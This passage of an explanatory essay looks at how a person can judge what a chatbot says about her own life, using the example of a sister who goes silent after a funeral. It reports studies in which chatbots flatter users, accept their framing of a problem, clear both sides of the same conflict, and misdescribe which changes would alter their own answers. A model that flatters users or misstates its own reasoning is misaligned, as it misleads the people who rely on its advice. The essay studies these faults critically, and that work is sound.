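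Eleven people said they came to trust the chatbot by confirming that its information was credible. One noticed that a reply was similar to what a doctor had said, and another liked being able to ask for references. These are sensible ways to check medical or other public facts, but not the chatbot's interpretation of somebody's motives.

Seventeen participants had learned to shape the chatbot's replies by giving feedback, adding background or rewriting their instructions, and this also increased their trust. One liked the chatbot because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Another felt "unseen" by its replies, changed the instructions, and then reported feeling validated and relieved. More background can make advice more relevant. But if users keep adjusting a chatbot until it feels right, its replies may get closer to what they want to hear without becoming more accurate,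 and they can't judge accuracy by whether they feel understood.

Asking for disagreement has a similar weakness. In *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, Tseng and Liang (2026) studied 25 people who asked AI for advice on sex, dating and relationships, and found that they too prompted it in particular ways to get round limitations such as sycophancy. But Cheng and colleagues' disagreeable chatbot criticised people because it had been instructed to. If the woman types "be brutally honest about what I did wrong", she will get a list of faults even if she behaved impeccably. The list may still include something she hadn't considered, but it shouldn't count as a second opinion against her.

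These studies describe small groups of volunteers who already used chatbots regularly, so they can't show how common these habits are. They also can't show whether the habits work, because nobody checked the advice against the facts of the participants' lives.

### Satisfaction and accuracy

Studies of personal advice have usually measured what people think of it rather than whether it was right. In *Do LLMs Give Good Romantic Relationship Advice?*, Manchanda, Moharir and colleagues (2026) showed 102 Americans one invented relationship problem, adapted from a Reddit post, with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Average satisfaction was 4.24 out of 5 for Gemini and 4.15 for GPT-5, and participants rated both as fairly reliable, at about 5 out of 7.

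Despite its title, the study doesn't establish that the advice was good. The couple was fictional, so the advice had no facts about them to get wrong, and participants had no human advice to compare it with. Cheng and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since people in their experiments were more satisfied with replies that made them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends.

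None of the studies described here directly measured how well people judge the accuracy of a chatbot's claims about their own lives. Cheng and colleagues used real conflicts but had no independent account of them. Lee's predictions were about the participants but were all invented. Park and colleagues knew which reasoning was faulty but used scenes involving strangers. In the persuasion experiments, people without feedback couldn't tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one, but the questions were about subjects with correct answers, such as physics and logic, rather than the participants' lives.

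Researchers could test some claims directly by recruiting both people in a quarrel and privately asking each what they had done, thought and intended. One of them would then discuss the quarrel with a chatbot and rate how likely each of its claims was to be true, and the researchers would compare these ratings with the other person's account. That account could be wrong or self-serving, so it would be a better check on "she hasn't read your messages" than on "she resents you". The study would also need a group that made its own guesses without a chatbot. Otherwise, if people believed too many false claims about the other person, researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had misled them or they already believed those claims.

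## Deciding what to believe, claim by claim

A single reply to the woman can contain a correct rule about probate, an invented inheritance and a guess about her sister, so its parts deserve different levels of trust. She would do better to split the reply into claims and decide whether to believe each one based on what could show it to be wrong. None of the studies described here tested the whole method, but researchers have tested several of its checks.

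| Kind of claim | Example | How far to trust it unchecked | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fact | Anyone can order a copy of a will after probate | Quite far if many sources cover it, less if few do | The official page, read by the woman herself |
| Private detail she supplied | The silence has lasted nine days | As far as her own memory | The dates on her messages |
| Private fact nobody supplied | Her father left her the house | No further than a stranger's guess | The will |
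| Someone else's thoughts or motives | Her sister is angry | As one possibility to consider | Her sister, and to some extent people who have spoken to her |
| Advice | Wait a month | No further than the claims it depends on | Whether it would still be sensible if those claims were false |

She can start with the advice and work back to its assumptions. "Give her a month" depends on her sister being angry and on time alone helping an angry sister. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her sister is angry and, if she is, a 60 per cent chance that leaving her alone will help. The chance that both are true is then 30 per cent. Waiting might still turn out well for some other reason, but the chatbot hasn't given her one.

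### How far a reply should move a belief

Bayes' rule can weigh the chatbot's reply in the same way as it weighed the sister's behaviour:

odds after the reply = odds before it × P(R | angry) / P(R | not angry)

R is the reply "She is probably angry".

Suppose the woman starts at even odds, and the chatbot would give this reply 80 per cent of the time if her sister were angry and 80 per cent of the time if she were not. The fraction is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the odds stay even and she has learned nothing, however sensible the reply sounds. If the second figure is 40 per cent, the fraction is 2 and the odds become two to one, a probability of 67 per cent. If she had started at one to three, the odds would become two to three, or 40 per cent, and anger would still be the less likely explanation.

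Even two to one may be too much. The chatbot's answer about her sister is based only on her message and general knowledge. If she has already taken the early departure and the silence into account, giving weight to that answer would count them twice.

An answer from the sister could move the odds much further. Suppose she would say she was upset about the will 70 per cent of the time if she were angry, and only 5 per cent of the time if she weren't. If she said so, the odds that she was angry would rise from even to 14 to 1. A denial would be weaker evidence, since angry people often say they are fine, but it would still reduce the probability of anger from 50 to about 24 per cent.

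### Estimating the two rates

The woman can't look up how often a chatbot calls people angry when they aren't, but she can get a rough idea by changing her message. One version could add that her sister asked about the house on her way out, and another that her sister cried through the service and hasn't answered anyone since. She would then send each version in ten new conversations and count the replies that say her sister is probably angry. A count of eight for both versions would suggest that the added details have little effect on the replies. Eight for the first and four for the second would suggest that they have some effect, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

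She should also ask again, suggesting a different explanation. If the chatbot answers "probably" to both "Is she angry about the will?" and "Is she just grieving?", it is agreeing with whatever she suggests.

These counts are only stand-ins for the rates in the formula. They show how the reply changes with the clues in the message. Her real message contains neither of the clues she added, so the true fraction is probably closer to 1. Past episodes would be a better test. She could describe the time her sister went quiet after their mother died, leaving out what she learned later, and see whether the chatbot also calls that silence anger. Few people have enough such episodes to calculate a reliable rate, but two or three confident mistakes would be informative.

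*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, describes a much larger test of this kind. They took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where readers judge who was in the wrong, changed details, and asked four models for a verdict. Trivial changes, such as different weather or a missing sentence, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. That is little more than noise, since the models contradicted themselves in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when the text stayed the same. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 per cent. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted made the models blame the narrator more, while adding a line of self-justification often backfired. The woman should therefore send the unchanged message several times before she draws any conclusion from the effect of a new detail.

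### Asking again and switching sides

Asking again in a fresh conversation is best at catching invented facts. The consistency experiment with SimpleQA showed that comparing just two answers can remove many errors. Asking again is much worse at catching bias, which can produce the same answer every time.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured one such bias. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek 1,000 conflicts from the same forum, each told once by the original poster, whom readers had cleared, and once from the other person's side. The chatbots could only answer that the narrator was in the wrong or wasn't. In the consumer apps, they cleared both narrators in 21 to 45 per cent of the conflicts, depending on the chatbot. Klem and Peters repeated each test three times in new conversations, and in 91.4 per cent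 of cases a chatbot either cleared both narrators every time or never did. Three identical verdicts in the woman's favour would therefore be weak evidence that she was in the right.

Retelling the story from the other side can expose this bias. The woman could describe the funeral as her sister might, ending with "Was I wrong to leave?" If the chatbot cleared her and then clears her sister, its verdict depends on who is talking. But she has to write her sister's account from what she knows, so it will still leave out anything she never knew. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results also suggest that the style of narration can change a verdict even when the events are the same. And because the test is about blame, a chatbot could judge both sisters consistently and still be wrong about why one of them left.

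Describing the quarrel as a stranger's may be a less reliable check, because the models that Yuan and colleagues tested usually settled on one interpretation of third-person accounts too.

### Asking which facts would change the answer

The woman could ask the chatbot, "What would you need to learn about my sister to change your mind?" A useful reply might mention whether her sister is answering other people, which the woman can find out. But the chatbot may be wrong about what would change its answer.

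Several studies have tested this ability by having a model answer a question, edit the text so that its answer should change, and then answer the edited version. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked for the smallest sufficient edit typically changed too little and then gave the same answer as before. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model tried to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer would be 25, but the correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26.

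*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Larger models did better, with edits changing the model's answer 12 percentage points more often for each doubling in size. When a model was asked to identify its main reasons first, its edits looked more like a person's but changed its answer less often. A convincing list of reasons may therefore be a worse guide to what the model does.

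The woman should therefore test the suggested change. She should do this in a new conversation, because *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* also found that leaving the first answer in view strongly affects the second. These tests all used short tasks with fixed answers, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same precautions help with family quarrels.

### Questions first, and rival explanations

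Having the chatbot ask her questions before it gives advice can bring out facts she forgot to mention, but it can also make her careless. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. Some of its recommendations broke a requirement the person had stated. When the assistant asked questions, people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They accepted a fault more often when it concerned the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. If the chatbot asks the woman about her sister's health, she should check what it then says on that subject most carefully.

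Asking a chatbot for rival explanations is one way to counter its tendency to accept the user's assumptions. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90 per cent of replies, compared with 60 per cent for people. One user asked how to stop overthinking when others don't text back. GPT-4o said the anxiety was understandable, while a person suggested remembering all the times the user had been unable to reply.

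Fong and colleagues showed that asking for several explanations makes a reply more tentative, but they didn't show whether such a list helps users judge the other person more accurately. The list may also leave out the true explanation, and the five it includes may not be equally likely. The list is most useful if the woman asks what she would expect to see if each explanation were true, and then checks whether she sees it.

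### Checking records

The best check on a claim about what a document says is the document itself. The will shows what the father left, and the messages on the woman's phone show when her sister last replied. But she has to open them, and people often don't check sources. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot was told to always link to its sources, yet those links accounted for only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages participants visited. For a rule about wills, the probate service's own page is a better source than three articles that may have copied one another.

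Records are less useful for checking claims about motives. A March email in which the sister complains about the will would show what she wrote then, but she may have felt differently by the funeral.

### Asking the other person

Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments to test whether imagining someone else's point of view helps people judge what that person thinks or feels. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting fake smiles and predicting a partner's tastes. Across all the experiments, imagining the other person's point of view made people slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a separate survey of 336 people, about two thirds expected it to help.

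Only the last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner, while others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

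| What the predictor did first | Ratings predicted exactly, out of 20 | Ratings they thought they had predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's point of view | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking improved accuracy only on the statements the couple had discussed. Every group greatly overestimated its success, and people's confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, also recommends asking as the most widely effective method. It concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method.

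Asking was easy in the experiment because the partners were willing to answer, the topics were mostly harmless, and the questions were the ones on the test. The woman's sister may not reply, or may say she is fine when she isn't. Still, a chatbot that explains an absent person's silence is rearranging existing information, which is close to imagining, so the woman would probably learn more from one honest exchange with her sister than from ten more prompts.

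### When both people correct the guesses

*ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replays a couple's text-message argument as a scene with two small cartoon figures. A language model suggests what each partner was thinking. Each partner first corrects the guesses about their own thoughts and then, without seeing the other's changes, corrects the guesses about their partner's thoughts. The system reveals both versions at once, and the couple watch the scene together.

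Ten couples tried it on real conflicts more than a week old. One woman had taken "let's cool down for a bit" as the start of a long silence, but her partner had meant a short pause before they went on talking. Neither she nor a chatbot could have known that from the messages.

The study also offers a rare, if rough, check on a model's guesses about real people's feelings. Participants made 142 decisions about guesses about themselves, accepting 65 per cent, changing 30 per cent and rejecting 6 per cent. They changed or rejected about a third even though the model had the whole exchange and a note from each partner about their main concern and emotion. The true error rate could be higher, because a plausible suggestion may influence what people remember feeling. Participants accepted 69 per cent of the guesses about their partner, although they couldn't know whether those were right.

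Afterwards, participants were more confident that they understood their partner. The study had no control group, so the change could have come from spending an hour thinking about the quarrel, and nobody measured whether the confidence was justified. The method also requires both partners to be willing. In earlier interviews, one woman described each partner consulting a chatbot alone instead as "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other".

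### When asking is dangerous

The researchers excluded couples with partner violence or severe psychological distress, because showing each person the other's thoughts could create unacceptable risks without clinical or crisis support. For similar reasons, someone who fears a partner's temper shouldn't test a chatbot's theory by asking the partner, "Are you angry with me?" Retelling the story from the violent person's side is a poor check too, since it invites the chatbot to find excuses. A domestic abuse adviser is a better source, because staying safe is more urgent than understanding the partner's motives. If the woman has any reason to think her sister might harm herself, she should get someone to check on her or call the emergency services, whatever the silence means.

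People may find it easier to keep asking the chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who had sought advice from chatbots for a week were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert, by more than half a standard deviation in each case. With two of the three chatbot versions, they had also become less comfortable asking people. But being comfortable with a chatbot doesn't mean it is better informed, and it can't visit the sister or arrange a safe place to stay.

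### The cost of too little trust

A user who responds to these failures by believing nothing a chatbot writes would reject many correct answers. In the Artificial Analysis test, about 13 per cent of Claude Fable 5.2's full answers to difficult specialist questions were wrong, so rejecting all of them would mean losing about 87 right answers for every 13 wrong ones avoided.

Whether a claim is worth checking depends on the stakes. If it has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and acting on the error would waste ten hours, the expected loss is one hour, so a five-minute check that would catch the error is worthwhile. A film recommendation isn't worth checking. Warnings deserve attention even when they are probably wrong. If the chatbot mentions that the woman's sister could be ill, phoning the cousin would take her little effort, while dismissing the idea as another guess could seriously harm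 her sister.

### Who should do the checking

A fair objection is that all this testing puts the work on the wrong person. A company sells a chatbot that makes things up, and a grieving woman has to run twenty conversations to find out how often it does. The people who most need a reliable answer may also be the least able to check whether they got one.

Klem and Peters' results support the objection. They tested the same models through both the consumer apps and the companies' developer channels. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides of a conflict.

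| Model | Developer channel | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Something in three of the apps apparently made the chatbot more likely to take the user's side, and something in DeepSeek's app made it less likely. The experiment can't show what, but the companies control the likely causes, such as hidden instructions about tone. Researchers usually test the developer channel, so published figures may understate the bias that ordinary users encounter.

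Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the way they set up the task mattered more than any change to the story. They used three set-ups, which differed in several ways, including where the instructions appeared and whether the model had to choose from a fixed list of verdicts. A model reached the same verdict under all three only 36 per cent of the time. Part of this disagreement arises because free-form advice is hard to sort into verdicts, and two human readers doing so agreed only 66 per cent of the time. In an app, the developer makes most of these set-up choices.

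But however well a company designs its chatbot, it can't find out why the woman's sister left the funeral. The woman can ring the cousin, read the will and ask her sister. It makes sense for companies to measure and reduce the faults that affect all their users, and to publish the results for the apps people actually use. Users would still have to supply and check the facts of their own lives.

Some design changes would make it easier for users to judge each claim. A chatbot could state its assumptions, as in "If she's angry about the will, some space may help, but if she hasn't answered anyone, ring her today." It could mark which sentences came from a search, a stored note or the user's message, though a model can't reliably trace the source of everything it writes. It could also present its guesses about people as drafts to correct, as ASIDE does, and make accepting a guess take as much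 deliberate effort as changing it. After asking questions, it could point out which parts of its advice depend on the answers, because participants in Zheng and colleagues' study tended not to challenge those parts.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that software could highlight contradictions in a reply, since people rely less on wrong answers when they can see inconsistencies. This wouldn't help when a reply is wrong but consistent. There is less evidence that stated assumptions protect users, and confidence labels, which seemed just as sensible, made little difference when researchers tested them. But unlike "70 per cent confident", a stated assumption gives the woman something she can check, such as whether her sister has answered anyone else.
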